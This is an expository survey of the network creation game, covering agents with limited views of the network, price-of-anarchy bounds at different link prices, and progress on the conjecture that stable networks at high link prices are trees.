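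These results suggest that cycles are rare, though random starting networks are a weak test for cycles that need a special arrangement. Bilò and colleagues simulated about 36,000 runs of the max game, with agents taking turns in a fixed order and playing full best responses to the part of the network they could see. Five runs entered a cycle. For almost every combination of settings, more than 95% of the runs settled within seven rounds, with each agent taking one turn per round. The two sets of simulations differ in too many ways to say why only one of them produced cycles. For example, Bilò and colleagues used link prices from 0.025 to 10 and allowed an agent to change many links at once.

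Both studies started from random networks and gave all agents the same simple rule. A later section covers experiments that test whether people and AI agents settle as readily.

### Agents that see only their neighbourhood

Even a greedy agent has to know its distance to every other agent before and after a change, which is a strong assumption for a network as large as the internet. Bilò and colleagues instead give each agent a sight radius r. The agent knows the network up to r steps away and may link only to agents it can see. It does not know the rest of the network, or even how many agents there are, although its true cost still depends on the whole network.

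Bilò and colleagues assume that such an agent is extremely cautious and makes a change only if it would gain in every network consistent with what it sees. They call a network that is stable in this sense a local knowledge equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a local knowledge equilibrium, because the actual network is one of the possible networks and no change helps the agent there. The reverse is false, and the additional equilibria can raise the price of anarchy compared with full knowledge but cannot lower it.

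In the sum game, a cautious agent refuses any change that would increase its distance to an agent exactly r steps away, at the edge of its view, because any number of unseen agents might lie behind that one. For all other changes, the worst case is that nothing lies beyond the edge, so the agent counts only how much a new link would shorten its distances to the agents it can see. It therefore overestimates the danger of rearranging its links and underestimates the benefit of adding to them, and both errors make it less likely to change them.

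A long cycle in the max game shows how bad the result can be. Suppose 1,000 agents form a cycle in which each pays for one link, with α = 4 and r = 5. The farthest agent is 500 steps away, so each agent has a cost of 504. A link straight across the cycle would cost 4 and reduce the largest distance to 250. But each agent sees only five others on each side, so it sees a path with itself in the middle. New links could reduce its largest visible distance from 5 to 1 at best, which would save 4, and it would have to spend at least 4 on them, so it has no reason to buy any. It also won't drop the link it has, which appears to be its only connection to everyone on that side. The cycle is therefore stable, and it costs about 84 times as much as a star.

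The ratio keeps growing for longer cycles. Whenever α is at least r − 1, the price of anarchy in the max game is at least proportional to n/(1 + α). For any fixed radius r of 2 or more, Bilò and colleagues construct networks whose cost relative to the optimum grows at least like n^(1/(2r − 2)), however high α is. When r = 2, this bound is the square root of n.

The long cycle is not stable in the sum game when r is 3 or more. An agent could swap its link to its neighbour for one to the next agent along, which would bring everyone further down that side one step closer. Bilò and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate network, a long grid whose opposite sides join up, as on the surface of a ring. An agent in this grid sees at most 4r² others and can shorten its distance to each by at most r − 1, so the total saving it can see is less than 4r³. If α is at least 4r³, the agent adds no links.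 When α is between 4r³ and n, and r is not too large compared with √n, the price of anarchy is at least proportional to n/r.

If agents can see r steps away and r is above 1 + 2√α, local knowledge equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria. A direct link to someone r steps away would also shorten an agent's distances to others near the far end of the path, for a total saving of about r²/4. In a stable network this saving cannot exceed α, so nobody can be r steps away, and every agent sees the whole network.

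At α = 100 in a large network, these results mean agents with a radius of 2 can be stuck in a very expensive network, while agents with a radius of 22 are as well informed as in the original game. Neither argument applies to radii from 3 to 21, and Bilò and colleagues leave most of this range open.

In their simulations of the max game, a fairly small radius was enough. When they started from random trees of 100 agents and gave each agent a radius of 7, the average agent could see more than 99 agents, itself included, in the final network. At α = 10, the cost of the final networks fell sharply once r exceeded 6. One advantage of a narrow view was that the most and least expensive positions in the network differed less in cost, because networks with a few highly connected hubs were less likely to form.

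### How much of the loss comes from caution

In the model of Bilò and colleagues, agents see only part of the network and assume the worst about the rest. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner drop the worst-case assumption. Their agents can still link only to others within r steps, but they can try out changes, observe the actual cost of each, and keep the best option. An internet operator might do this by sending test messages.

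With r = 1, an agent can link only to those it is already linked to, so a path stays a path and the price of anarchy is proportional to n. With r = 2 or more, the price of anarchy is at most of the order of α/r + r when r is below 2√α, and of the order of √α when r is larger. For some link prices, a small radius is enough to make every locally stable network a Nash equilibrium. A radius of 6 is enough if α lies between 1 and √(n/2), and the price of anarchy is then at most a constant. If α is above 12n log n, a radius of 2 is enough.

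The comparison suggests that much of the damage in the first model arises because agents cannot predict what a change will do. A follow-up by Bilò and co-authors, summarised by Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner, also suggests this. Its agents had information about the whole network, such as their distance to every other agent, but still had to judge each change by its worst case. In the sum game, the price of anarchy remained proportional to the smaller of 1 + α and n.

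Agents that can test changes can still end up with a network that costs more than necessary. Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner show this with a complete binary tree, in which every agent except those at the bottom has two agents below it and pays for the links to them. A new link to someone within r steps shortens any distance by at most r − 1, so it saves its buyer at most (r − 1)n. If α = (r − 1)n, no agent will buy one, and deleting or swapping links does not help either. The tree's depth grows with the logarithm of n, and its cost relative to a star is at least proportional to (log n)/r. An agent at the bottom might gain from a link to the far side of the tree, but it can test only links to agents within r steps.

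## How costly a stable network can be

Kawald and Lenzner's simulated agents nearly always ended in a star, which has the lowest social cost of any network at link prices of 2 or more. Other networks are also stable at these prices, and the price of anarchy depends on the worst of them. Nobody can list every stable network of 20,000 agents, so researchers bound the worst one's cost indirectly. In a stable network, no agent can gain by changing its own links, so each possible change gives an inequality the network must satisfy. A few well-chosen inequalities are enough to bound the social cost.

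### From depth to cost

Albers and co-authors (2006) found the most useful of these inequalities. For any agent r in a stable network, we can choose a shortest path from every other agent to r so that the paths together form a tree. This tree has n − 1 links, and its depth d is the distance from r to the farthest agent.

Now suppose that another agent v keeps the tree links it pays for, drops all its other purchases and buys a link to r. The whole tree survives, so v can reach any agent x in at most 1 + d(r, x) steps. If v pays for t_v links of the tree, and D(r) is the sum of r's distances to all agents, v's new cost is at most

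α(t_v + 1) + D(r) + n − 1.

Since the network is stable, v's present cost cannot be higher than this. Agent r needs no new link, so its present cost is at most αt_r + D(r). Each tree link has one payer, so the numbers t_v add up to n − 1 over all agents, and adding up the costs gives

social cost ≤ 2α(n − 1) + nD(r) + (n − 1)².

This bound does not depend on the number of links in the network. A stable network may have many more than n − 1 links, but the total cost of its links and distances cannot exceed the bound.

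Demaine and colleagues compare the bound with the cost of a star, which is at least α(n − 1) + n(n − 1). The link term in the bound is twice the star's. If the tree has depth d, every agent is within d steps of r, so D(r) is at most d(n − 1), and the two distance terms together are less than (d + 1) · n(n − 1). The stable network therefore costs at most d + 1 times the optimum. Any agent can serve as r, so this ratio is small if at least one agent is close to all the others.

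The comparison overstates how much a stable network can cost relative to the star, because the star's distances add up to 2(n − 1)², almost twice the figure used. When α is small compared with n, the true limit is close to (d + 1)/2.

### A bound from a single path

Fabrikant and co-authors proved in 2003 that the price of anarchy is O(√α), which means it is at most a fixed multiple of √α. Given the depth bound, the proof takes only a few lines.

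Suppose two agents u and v are D steps apart and u buys a link to v. Agent u is then D − 1 steps closer to v, D − 3 steps closer to the next agent on the path between them, D − 5 steps closer to the one after that, and so on. These savings add up to D²/4, rounded down. (The same sum appeared above for agents that see only r steps.) In a stable network the total cannot exceed α, so D is at most √(4α + 1), and

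price of anarchy ≤ 1 + √(4α + 1).

In a stable network at α = 50, no two agents are more than 14 steps apart, and the total cost is at most 15 times the optimum, however many agents there are.

This argument is limited because it counts only the agents on one path. If 20,000 agents form a network with a diameter of 14, almost all of them are off that path, and a new link would bring u closer to many of them too. The bound also becomes loose at high link prices. At α = n = 20,000, it allows a ratio of about 284.

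Albers and co-authors improved on it with a bound of 15(1 + x^(1/3)), where x is the smaller of α²/n and n²/α. When α is at most of the order of √n, x does not grow with n, so neither does the bound. Demaine and colleagues report that Lin independently proved the same result for low prices in a class project in 2003. The bound of Albers and co-authors is weakest at α = n, where it is 15(1 + n^(1/3)). For 20,000 agents that is about 422, which is worse than the older bound, but for a million agents the new bound is 1,515 and the old one is 2,001.

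### Counting the agents nearby

Demaine and colleagues made further progress by counting how many agents must be near each agent. They first showed that in a stable network with α ≥ 1, every agent has more than n/(2α) agents within two steps, counting itself.

With 20,000 agents and α = 50, n/(2α) = 200. If an agent u already has more than half of all agents within two steps, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, at least 10,000 agents are more than two steps away. A shortest path from each of them to u passes through exactly one agent two steps from u, so we can group the distant agents by that agent and include it in the group. If u bought a link to it, u would be one step closer to everyone in the group. For a group of more than 50, this would reduce u's total distance by more than the link's cost, so no group in a stable network is larger than 50. The groups together have more than 10,000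 members, so there must be more than 200 groups, each containing an agent exactly two steps from u.

With so many agents near u, the others must be close to u too. Suppose some agent v were six steps from u. It would be at least four steps from each of the 200 or more agents around u, and a link to u would bring all of them within three steps. The link would add 50 to v's cost and reduce its total distance to other agents by more than 200. No agent can therefore be six steps from any other, so the depth is at most 5 and the price of anarchy is at most 6, compared with 15 from the single-path argument. Using the star's exact cost instead of the rounded one lowers the ratio to just under 3.

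The proof works whenever n/(2α) is at least α, which means that α is at most √(n/2), or 100 for 20,000 agents. It cannot rule out a distance of five. An agent v five steps from u may already be three steps from most of the agents around u, and a link to u would bring it no closer to them. The link would shorten v's distance to u by four steps and its distance to each of u's direct partners by at least two, but the total reduction can be less than 50 if u has few partners.

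When the link cost α is lower still, some agent must have many direct partners. At α = 20, each of the 20,000 agents has more than 500 others within two steps. If no agent had more than Δ partners, at most 1 + Δ² agents could be that close, so some agent has at least 23 partners. Anyone four steps from this agent would save more than 20 by linking to it, so in a stable network the depth measured from this agent is at most 3, and the price of anarchy is at most 4. Demaine and colleagues prove this bound for every α below the cube root of n/2, which is about 21.5 here.

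### Repeating the count at larger distances

With a million agents and α = 10,000, the first count guarantees only 50 agents within two steps. A link to the center of such a small group is not worth 10,000. Demaine and colleagues therefore use the count for a short distance to derive a count for a longer distance.

Suppose every agent has more than Y agents within k steps, and let u be an agent with at most half of all agents within 2k + 3 steps. The agents exactly 2k + 3 steps from u form a ring. Pick centres from this ring, each more than 2k steps from the others, until every agent on the ring is within 2k steps of a centre. Assign each ring agent to one of the centres within 2k steps of it, and each agent beyond the ring to the same centre as the ring agent on its path to u.

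If u bought a link to one of the centres, it could reach the ring agents assigned to that centre in at most 2k + 1 steps. This would shorten its paths to them and to everyone behind them by at least two steps each. Since u has not bought the link, at most α/2 agents are behind each centre. At least n/2 agents are beyond the ring, so there are at least n/α centres. Each centre has more than Y agents within k steps, and no agent is that close to two centres. All these agents are within 3k + 3 steps of u, so u has more than Y · n/α agents within that distance.

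In the example, n/α is 100, and one round is enough. It starts with more than 50 agents within 2 steps of every agent and shows that more than 5,000 are within 9 steps. An agent 21 steps from another agent u could then link to u and get at least two steps closer to each of the more than 5,000 agents around u. The total gain would be more than 10,000, which exceeds the price of the link. No such gain is possible in a stable network, so nobody is more than 20 steps from anyone else, and the ratio is at most 21. The round ends early if some agent has more than half of all agents within seven steps. In that case, a similar argument shows that everyone is within 15 steps of that agent, and the ratio is at most 16. Both bounds are well below the single-path bound at this price, which is 201.

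At higher prices the step needs repeating. The distances grow from 2 to 9, 30, 93 and so on, roughly tripling each time, while the guaranteed number of agents increases by a factor of n/α. If α is below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, this factor is more than n^ε. After about 1/ε rounds the guaranteed number would exceed n, so before then some agent must have more than half of all agents within the distance reached. If that distance is k and α is below n/2, everyone is within 2k + 1 steps of this agent, since anyone farther away would gain by linking to it. Neither the number of rounds nor the final distance depends on n. Demaine and colleagues obtain

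price of anarchy ≤ 4.667 · 3^⌈1/ε⌉ + 8,

where ⌈1/ε⌉ is 1/ε rounded up.

These bounds are called constant because they do not grow with the number of agents, but the constant can be very large. For α just below √n, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 50. For α just below n^0.9, the bound is about 276,000. The bound of Albers and co-authors grows with n for this α, but it is smaller until the network has around 10^16 agents.

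### Link prices close to n

When α is as high as n, the factor n/α is no more than 1, so the number of agents stops growing from round to round. Demaine and colleagues solve this by placing the ring farther out, at distance 4k + 1. A link to a centre on this ring would bring u at least 2k steps closer to everyone behind the centre, instead of two. Fewer agents can then be behind each centre, so there must be more centres, at least kn/α. At α = n, each round increases the distance from k to 5k + 1 and multiplies the number of agents by k, a factor that grows with every round.

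With a million agents and α = n, a connected network has more than 5 agents within 5 steps of any agent. The following rounds guarantee more than 25 agents within 26 steps, more than 650 within 131 steps and more than 85,000 within 656 steps. The next round would guarantee about 56 million, more than the network contains, so the process must have ended by then with some agent within a short distance of half the agents.

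After j rounds the number of agents is roughly 5 raised to the power j²/2. This number cannot exceed n, so j is at most of the order of √log n. The distance reached is about 5^j, so for every α below 12n log₂ n the price of anarchy is at most 2^O(√log n), or 2 raised to some fixed multiple of √log n. This bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, but faster than any power of log n.

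The result has little practical use for networks of ordinary size. In the example, it allows distances of several thousand steps, but the single-path argument already limits them to 2,000. It does show that the worst ratio cannot grow like √n or n^(1/3), as the earlier bounds allowed.

### Why whole-number prices are different

Bounds such as 4 and 6 leave open whether large stable networks are really several times as expensive as the optimum. For a fixed link price they usually are not. Graham and colleagues prove that if α is above 2 and not a whole number, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the number of agents grows. For n > α³ it is at most

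1 + (200α⁶ / (α − ⌊α⌋)²) · √(log n / n),

where ⌊α⌋ is α rounded down. If α is a whole number, the ratio does not tend to 1. For large n it is at least about 3/2 − 3/(4α), which is 1.125 at α = 2, 1.25 at α = 3, and close to 1.5 at high prices.

The random-link argument described earlier covers networks in which every agent has more than √(n log n) neighbours. In any other network, some agent v has at most √(n log n) neighbours. Graham and colleagues sort the other agents by their distance from v, which is never more than 4 when n exceeds α³.

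If an agent w is two steps from v, at most ⌊α⌋ − 1 other agents can have a shortest path to v through w, because otherwise v would gain by linking to w.

Now suppose that an agent w, also two steps from v, has bought d links to other agents at that distance. It could replace them with links to all of v's neighbours and still reach everyone two steps from v in at most two steps. Each dropped link saves w α but adds at most one step to its distance from the agent at the other end and from each agent behind it, for a total of at most ⌊α⌋ steps. If α is not a whole number, w therefore gains at least α − ⌊α⌋ per dropped link, and if d is large enough, the total gain exceeds the cost of the new links. In a stable network, d can therefore be at most α/(α − ⌊α⌋) times the number of v's neighbours.

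Since v has few neighbours, the network has only a small fraction of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Few agents can be three or four steps from v, because each of them must have at least n/α agents within two steps, and the network has too few links for many distant agents to meet this condition. Most other agents also have few neighbours, and the same holds for distances from them. Almost all pairs are therefore two steps apart, as in a star, and the social cost is close to 2n².

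If α is a whole number, the profit α − ⌊α⌋ is zero and the limit on d disappears. Albers and co-authors had earlier described a network that fits this case. Its core is a complete network, and each core agent also pays for links to α − 1 outer agents, which have no other links.

At α = 3, each core agent has two outer agents. A core agent that drops a link to another core agent saves 3, but it moves one step further from that agent and that agent's two outer agents, which adds 3 to its cost. An outer agent that buys a link to another core agent pays 3 and moves one step closer to that agent and its two outer agents, which saves 3. Neither change lowers the agent's total cost, so no agent has a reason to make it, although the core has far more links than a planner would build. With 100 core agents and 200 outer agents, the social cost is 224,150, about 1.25 times the 179,699 for a star of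 300 agents.

The network is stable only when α is exactly 3. At 3.01, core agents gain 0.01 by dropping a link, and at 2.99, outer agents gain 0.01 by buying one. Distances are whole numbers, so the total distance a link saves is also a whole number and can equal the link price only if that price is whole. Real networks can be at risk at other prices too, because agents that ignore a gain of 0.01 would also stay in the expensive network at 3.01.

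The formula for other prices also becomes weak when α is just above a whole number, because α − ⌊α⌋ is close to zero. Graham and colleagues ask whether there is one rate of convergence that holds for all these prices. Even at α = 2.5, the formula guarantees a ratio below 1.1 only for networks of more than 10^14 agents. They acknowledge that their constants are loose, so much smaller networks may already be close to the optimum.

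### High link prices and small blocks

When α is above n, the most expensive stable networks are difficult to analyse only if they contain cycles, because Fabrikant and co-authors showed in 2003 that a stable tree costs at most five times the optimum. In *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links*, Àlvarez and Messegué (2019) prove a constant bound for every α above (1 + ε)n, where ε can be any fixed positive number. They show that any cycles in stable networks at these prices are confined to small parts of the network, but they do not rule cycles out.

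The relevant part is a block, or biconnected component. A block is a group of at least three agents that stays connected when any one of them is removed and that can't be enlarged without losing this property. Every cycle is inside a block. Suppose a stable network has a block of b agents, and the largest distance between any two of them is h. Let u be the agent in the block with the lowest distance cost.

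If an agent v pays for two links of the block, it could replace both with a single link to u and save α. Through u, v would reach most agents in at most one step more than u needs. Since u's distance cost is no higher than v's, these extra steps would raise v's distance cost by at most n. The exceptions are the agents that u reaches only through v and one of the dropped links. To reach each of these, v would need a detour that adds at most 4h steps. In a stable network, the switch cannot lower v's total cost, so there must be at least (α − n)/(4h) such agents.

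An agent can thus keep two block links only if many others depend on them. The groups of dependent agents do not overlap when their buyers are equally far from u, and there are only h + 1 possible distances, so the groups have at most n(h + 1) members in total. The number of such pairs of links is therefore at most

4h(h + 1) · n/(α − n).

At α = (1 + ε)n this is 4h(h + 1)/ε, and the number of agents in the network has cancelled out.

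Earlier work had shown that a block in a stable network needs more links than agents. If each agent paid for exactly one link in the block, the average agent would have two. The average must in fact be at least 2 + 1/16, because agents with only two links in the block cannot be too common in any one area. The number of extra links, beyond one per agent, must therefore grow at least in proportion to b, the number of agents in the block.

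The two requirements conflict in a large block. Àlvarez and Messegué adapt the growth argument of Demaine and colleagues to a single block and find that h is at most 2^O(√log b). The permitted number of extra links grows with h², far more slowly than b, so beyond some size a block needs more extra links than it is permitted. Every block's size is therefore at most a constant that depends only on ε. Agents outside the block are fewer than 125 steps from it, so the diameter of the whole network exceeds h by less than 250. The depth bound then limits the price of anarchy.

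This constant is also very large. At α = 1.5n, the inequalities rule out only blocks of more than about 2 × 10^20 agents. For α above 2n, Dippel and Vetta (2023) proved in *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* that every stable network is a tree, so the much better factor of 5 applies.

The method stops at α = n because of the step in which an agent exchanges two links for one. The exchange saves the agent α, but the detour through u can add a step to its distance to every other agent, which raises its cost by up to n. As α falls towards n, the difference between the saving and this added cost shrinks to zero, and the limit on extra links goes to infinity. Àlvarez and Messegué think that either a better argument will close the gap or stable networks with cycles exist at prices just above n.

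### The unsettled prices around n

| Link price α | Price of anarchy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | exactly 1 | Fabrikant and co-authors |
| from 1 to just below 2 | below 4/3 | Fabrikant and co-authors |
| fixed, above 2, not a whole number | tends to 1 as n grows | Graham and colleagues |
| fixed whole number, 2 or more | for large n, at least about 3/2 − 3/(4α) | Graham and colleagues |
| from 2 to (n/2)^(1/3) | at most 4 | Demaine and colleagues |
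| up to (n/2)^(1/2) | at most 6 | Demaine and colleagues |
| up to n^(1−ε) | at most 4.667 · 3^⌈1/ε⌉ + 8 | Demaine and colleagues |
| between n^(1−ε) and (1 + ε)n | at most 2^O(√log n) | Demaine and colleagues |
| above (1 + ε)n | at most a constant that depends on ε | Àlvarez and Messegué |
| above 2n | at most 5 | Dippel and Vetta, with the bound for trees by Fabrikant and co-authors |

Only one row of the table has an upper bound that grows with the number of agents. In the neighbouring rows, ε can be arbitrarily small but must stay fixed as n increases. Prices such as n/2, n/log n, n and n + √n are therefore all in the unsettled range once n is large.

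Fabrikant and co-authors conjectured that the price of anarchy is at most a constant for all link prices, and Demaine and colleagues made the same conjecture after proving their bounds. The conjecture was still open in September 2026. Schlegel (2026), in *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game*, writes that the most important open problem in the area is whether the price of anarchy can grow without limit when α is a fixed multiple of n.

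Near α = n, the conjecture depends only on whether stable networks can have an arbitrarily large diameter. The depth bound shows that a small diameter implies a low ratio, and here the converse also holds. At α = n, if an agent had more than half of all agents within k steps, everyone would be within 2k + 2 steps of it, by the same reasoning as before. In a stable network of diameter D, every agent has someone at least D/2 steps away, so at least half of all agents must be D/4 − 1 or more steps from it. The distances add up to at least (n²/2)(D/4 − 1), while a star costs less than 3n². The ratio is therefore at least D/24 − 1/6 and at most D + 1.

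A counterexample would thus have to be a family of stable networks in which typical distances keep growing with n, even though a link costs only about as much as a distance of one step to every other agent. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found such a family for the max game, where the ratio is therefore unbounded, and Schlegel verified the proof. But the construction does not give stable networks in the sum game. Dividing all costs in the sum game by n puts the link prices of the two games on the same scale, but an agent then minimises its average distance instead of its largest, so different changes are profitable.

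## When stable networks have no cycles

At link prices near n, nobody has ruled out stable networks with very long distances. Proving that every stable network at these prices is a tree would rule them out, because Fabrikant and co-authors showed that a stable tree costs less than five times the optimum, regardless of the number of agents or the link price.

### What a stable tree can cost

Every tree has a centroid, an agent whose removal leaves pieces of at most n/2 agents each. Let c be a centroid of a stable tree, and let v be an agent at the greatest distance d from c. At least n/2 agents, including c, are outside v's piece, and v reaches all of them through c. A link from v to c would shorten v's distance to each of them by d − 1. Since v has not bought this link, (d − 1)n/2 is at most α, so d is at most 1 + 2α/n.

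Any two agents are then at most 2 + 4α/n steps apart. The tree has as many links as a star, so only its distances can make it more expensive. Adding them up gives

cost of a stable tree / cost of a star < 1 + 4α/(α + 2n).

The fraction is always below 4, which gives the factor of 5. The formula gives lower limits at moderate values of α, 7/3 at α = n and 3 at α = 2n.

Bilò and Lenzner (2017), in *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game*, improved the bound for high prices by looking at who pays for each link. Suppose u pays for a link to v and neither is the centroid c. Then u must be nearer to c than v is, since otherwise u would gain by linking to c instead. Since u could have linked to any agent in the branch that starts at v but chose v, v must have the lowest total distance to the agents in that branch, which makes it the branch's centroid. Therefore, from the third step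 onwards, each step away from c leads into a branch at most half as large as the one before.

At least half of all agents are therefore near the start of a long path, at least three quarters are within one more step, and so on. By linking to the start, an agent at the end of the path would shorten its distance to nearly every other agent by almost the full length of the path, whereas the first argument counted only half the agents. Bilò and Lenzner conclude that no agent in a stable tree is more than α/n + 4 steps from the centroid and that the tree's cost is at most 3 + 2n/(2n + α) times the optimum.

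The two formulas give the same value, 3.4, at α = 3n. The older one gives the lower value when α is smaller than this and the newer one when α is larger, so no stable tree costs more than 3.4 times the optimum.

The upper bound cannot be lowered much at very high link prices. *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game*, a set of lecture slides (Mantis, 2014), reports that Fabrikant and co-authors also found stable networks whose cost comes arbitrarily close to three times the optimum. One example is a wide tree with d levels below its top agent, where α = (d − 1)n and each agent pays for the links to the many agents directly below it. Almost all agents are on the bottom level, and almost all pairs are 2d steps apart. The tree costs about (3d − 1)n², compared with (d + 1)n² for a star. With 10 levels the ratio is about 2.64, and the upper bound is 3.18. With 100 levels they are 2.96 and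 3.02.

### The original conjecture and its refutation

Fabrikant and co-authors conjectured that above some constant link price, all stable networks are trees, apart from degenerate ones they called transient. Mantis defines a transient equilibrium as one that agents can leave through a series of moves that do not change the mover's own cost, ending in a network that is not stable. The cycle of five agents is transient at α = 3. Agent 1 can move its link from agent 2 to agent 3 without changing its own cost, and agent 4 can then lower its cost by 1 by dropping its link to agent 5.

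The known exception was the Petersen graph, in which ten agents have three links each and are all within two steps of one another. It can be stable, but only as a transient equilibrium. If the conjecture had been true, the bound for trees would have limited the price of anarchy for non-transient equilibria at all link prices above the constant.

Albers, Eilts and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *On Nash equilibria for a network creation game* (2014), work they first presented in 2006. They showed that there are arbitrarily large networks with cycles that are stable and not transient for every α greater than 1 and at most √(n/2). Since √(n/2) grows without limit as n increases, no constant value of α is high enough to exclude cycles from all stable networks.

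The construction uses finite affine planes. An affine plane of order q has q² points and q² + q lines, with q points on each line. As in ordinary geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any point outside a line lies on exactly one parallel to it. Such planes exist for every prime q. Each point and each line becomes an agent. Each point is linked to every line through it, and parallel lines are linked to each other.

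Every agent in this network is within two steps of every other, because two points share a line, two lines either cross at a point or are parallel, and a point outside a line lies on one of its parallels. An additional link therefore saves its buyer only 1, which is less than α. Because the network has few alternative short routes, dropping a link adds at least q + 1 to the agent's distance cost when q is 3 or more.

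With q = 11, there are 121 points and 132 lines, or 253 agents. At α = 10, an agent that drops a link saves 10 but loses at least 12. The network has 2,112 links, over eight times as many as a tree, but costs about 11% more than a star. The counterexample refuted the tree conjecture but gave no reason to doubt that the price of anarchy is constant. The plane of order 2 gives the Petersen graph, in which ten agents have three links each.

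### Stable cycles just below n

Researchers replaced the original conjecture with a weaker one, that every stable network is a tree if α is above n. The revised conjecture also covers transient equilibria.

The threshold cannot be much lower than n. In *Tree Nash Equilibria in the Network Creation Game*, Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Müller (2018) give a stable network with cycles at α = n − 3 for every odd number of agents from five upwards. One such network has 103 agents, with α = 100. Two of the agents are hubs, and each hub pays for links to its own 49 outer agents. The other three agents, the connectors, each pay for a link to both hubs.

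A connector that drops its link to one hub saves 100 but moves two steps further from the 50 agents in that hub's group, so it gains nothing. If it replaces both links with one to another connector, it also saves 100 and adds 100 to its distance cost. An outer agent that buys a link to the other hub pays 100 and moves two steps closer to 50 agents, so it gains nothing either. No other change does better. At α = 99 an outer agent would buy the link, and at α = 101 a connector would drop a link, so this network is stable only at α = 100.

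This network is also transient. A connector can drop its link to a hub without changing its own cost, and any outer agent at that hub then gains 2 by linking to the other hub. The original conjecture would have excluded this network, but the revised one has to account for it.

Later papers state the result more broadly than the construction supports. *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* by Dippel and Vetta credits Mamageishvili and co-authors with refuting the conjecture for all α ≤ n − 3, and *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* credits them with refuting it for all α < n. Bilò and Lenzner cite them for stable cyclic networks at prices up to n − ε for every positive ε. The construction covers only α = n − 3 with odd n, but this still rules out any threshold of the form (1 − ε)n, because (n − 3)/n tends to 1.

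Some cyclic networks are stable over a wider range of lower prices. In one example, five hubs form a ring, and each pays for the link to the next hub and for links to an equal share of the outer agents. This network is stable for every α from 3n/5 to 4n/5. If α were lower, an outer agent would buy a link across the ring, and if α were higher, a hub would drop its link to the next hub.

### From n² down to 2n

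A stable network has no cycles when the link price α is above n². An agent that drops a link on a cycle can still go round the other way, so each of its distances grows by less than n and its total distance by less than n². Dropping the link therefore saves the agent more than it loses.

*The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games Is (Mostly) Constant* (Mihalák and Schlegel, 2013) was the first paper to lower this threshold to a fixed multiple of n, and later papers have reduced the multiple from 273 to 2.

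| All stable networks are trees for α above | With 1,000 agents | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | Fabrikant and co-authors |
| 12n log n | about 120,000 | Albers and colleagues |
| 273n | 273,000 | Mihalák and Schlegel |
| 65n | 65,000 | Mamageishvili and colleagues |
| 17n | 17,000 | Àlvarez and Messegué, in a 2017 preprint |
| 4n − 13 | 3,987 | Bilò and Lenzner |
| 3n − 3 | 2,997 | *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* |
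| 2n | 2,000 | Dippel and Vetta |

The price of anarchy is at most 3.4 for trees, so the last row means that the same bound holds for every α above 2n.

### Who pays for a shortest cycle

The proofs of the four lowest thresholds all use the fact that a shortest cycle in a stable network has no shortcuts. The distance between two agents on such a cycle is therefore the same in the whole network as it is along the cycle.

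Suppose an agent v pays for two links of the cycle. Take a link of the cycle that is as far from v as possible, and let u be the agent that pays for it. None of v's shortest paths needs this link, so u could swap it for a link to v without making any of them longer. Agent u would then reach everyone through v in at most one step more than v needs. The network is stable, so u cannot gain from the swap. With D for an agent's sum of distances, this means

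D(u) ≤ D(v) + n − 1.

Agent v could also drop both of its cycle links and buy one to u. This would save it α, and again none of u's paths would get longer. Since v cannot gain either,

D(v) + α ≤ D(u) + n − 1.

The second inequality requires u's total distance to exceed v's by at least α − n + 1, and the first limits the difference to n − 1. Both can hold only if α ≤ 2(n − 1), so at higher prices no agent pays for two links of a shortest cycle. A cycle has as many links as agents, so each agent then pays for exactly one, the link to the next agent round the cycle.

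Shortest cycles must also be long when links are expensive. Suppose such a cycle has k agents, each paying for the link to the next. Each step around the cycle changes the distance to a fixed agent x by at most one, and the changes sum to zero over a full round, so at most half of the steps lead closer to x. Therefore, at most half of the cycle's agents need their own link to reach x by a shortest path. Averaging over all n agents x, at least one agent on the cycle needs its link for at most n/2 destinations.

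If that agent drops its link, it can go the other way round, which adds at most k − 2 steps to each of these distances. In a stable network the total increase must be at least α, so (k − 2)n/2 ≥ α, or

k ≥ 2α/n + 2.

Mamageishvili and colleagues proved this bound for every link price, including prices at which one agent may pay for two of the cycle's links. A cycle must have at least 22 agents when α = 10n, and at least seven when α is just above 2n.

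### Counting links in two ways

A long cycle is hard to keep stable because its agents can bypass one another. Researchers turn this idea into a proof by studying blocks, the parts of a network that contain all its cycles, so a stable network without blocks is a tree.

The proofs for 273n and 65n bound the average number of block links per agent, counting each link at both ends. For the threshold of 65n, Mamageishvili and colleagues show that every agent in a block is within five steps of one with at least three block links, so the average must be at least 2 + 1/16. To show that the average is also at most 2 + 4n/(α − n), they take a tree of shortest paths from the agent with the lowest distance cost to everyone else and consider the agents that pay for block links outside the tree. These agents must be at least (α − n)/n steps apart along the tree, so they become rarer as α rises. The two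 bounds contradict each other when 4n/(α − n) is below 1/16, which happens when α is above 65n.

Bilò and Lenzner considered a single agent that pays for two links of a block, rather than using averages. The agent can drop one link and swap the other for a link to a well-chosen agent on the far side of a cycle. This saves α and adds at most 4n − 13 to its distance cost, so no network with such an agent is stable when α > 4n − 13.

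Dippel and Vetta returned to counting links but used the exact total. Suppose a stable network with α above 2n has a block of b agents, and let r be the agent in the block with the lowest distance cost. A tree of shortest paths to r uses b − 1 of the block's links. Let x be the number of remaining links in the block, which we call extra. Each link has two ends, so counting the block links at each agent and adding these counts gives exactly 2(b − 1) + 2x.

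The second count starts from three agents: u₀, which pays for an extra link, and u₁ and u₂, the next two agents on u₀'s path to r. Every agent in a block has at least two block links, and Dippel and Vetta prove that at most one of these three has only two block links.

The proof uses the fact that a neighbour of an agent with only two block links can bypass that agent by linking directly to the agent beyond it. The neighbour refrains only if enough agents outside the block depend on the agent it would bypass. If two of the three had only two block links, so many agents would depend on them that u₀ or u₁ would gain by swapping one of its links for a link to r. The swap would change that agent's cost by at most n − α/2, which is negative when α is above 2n.

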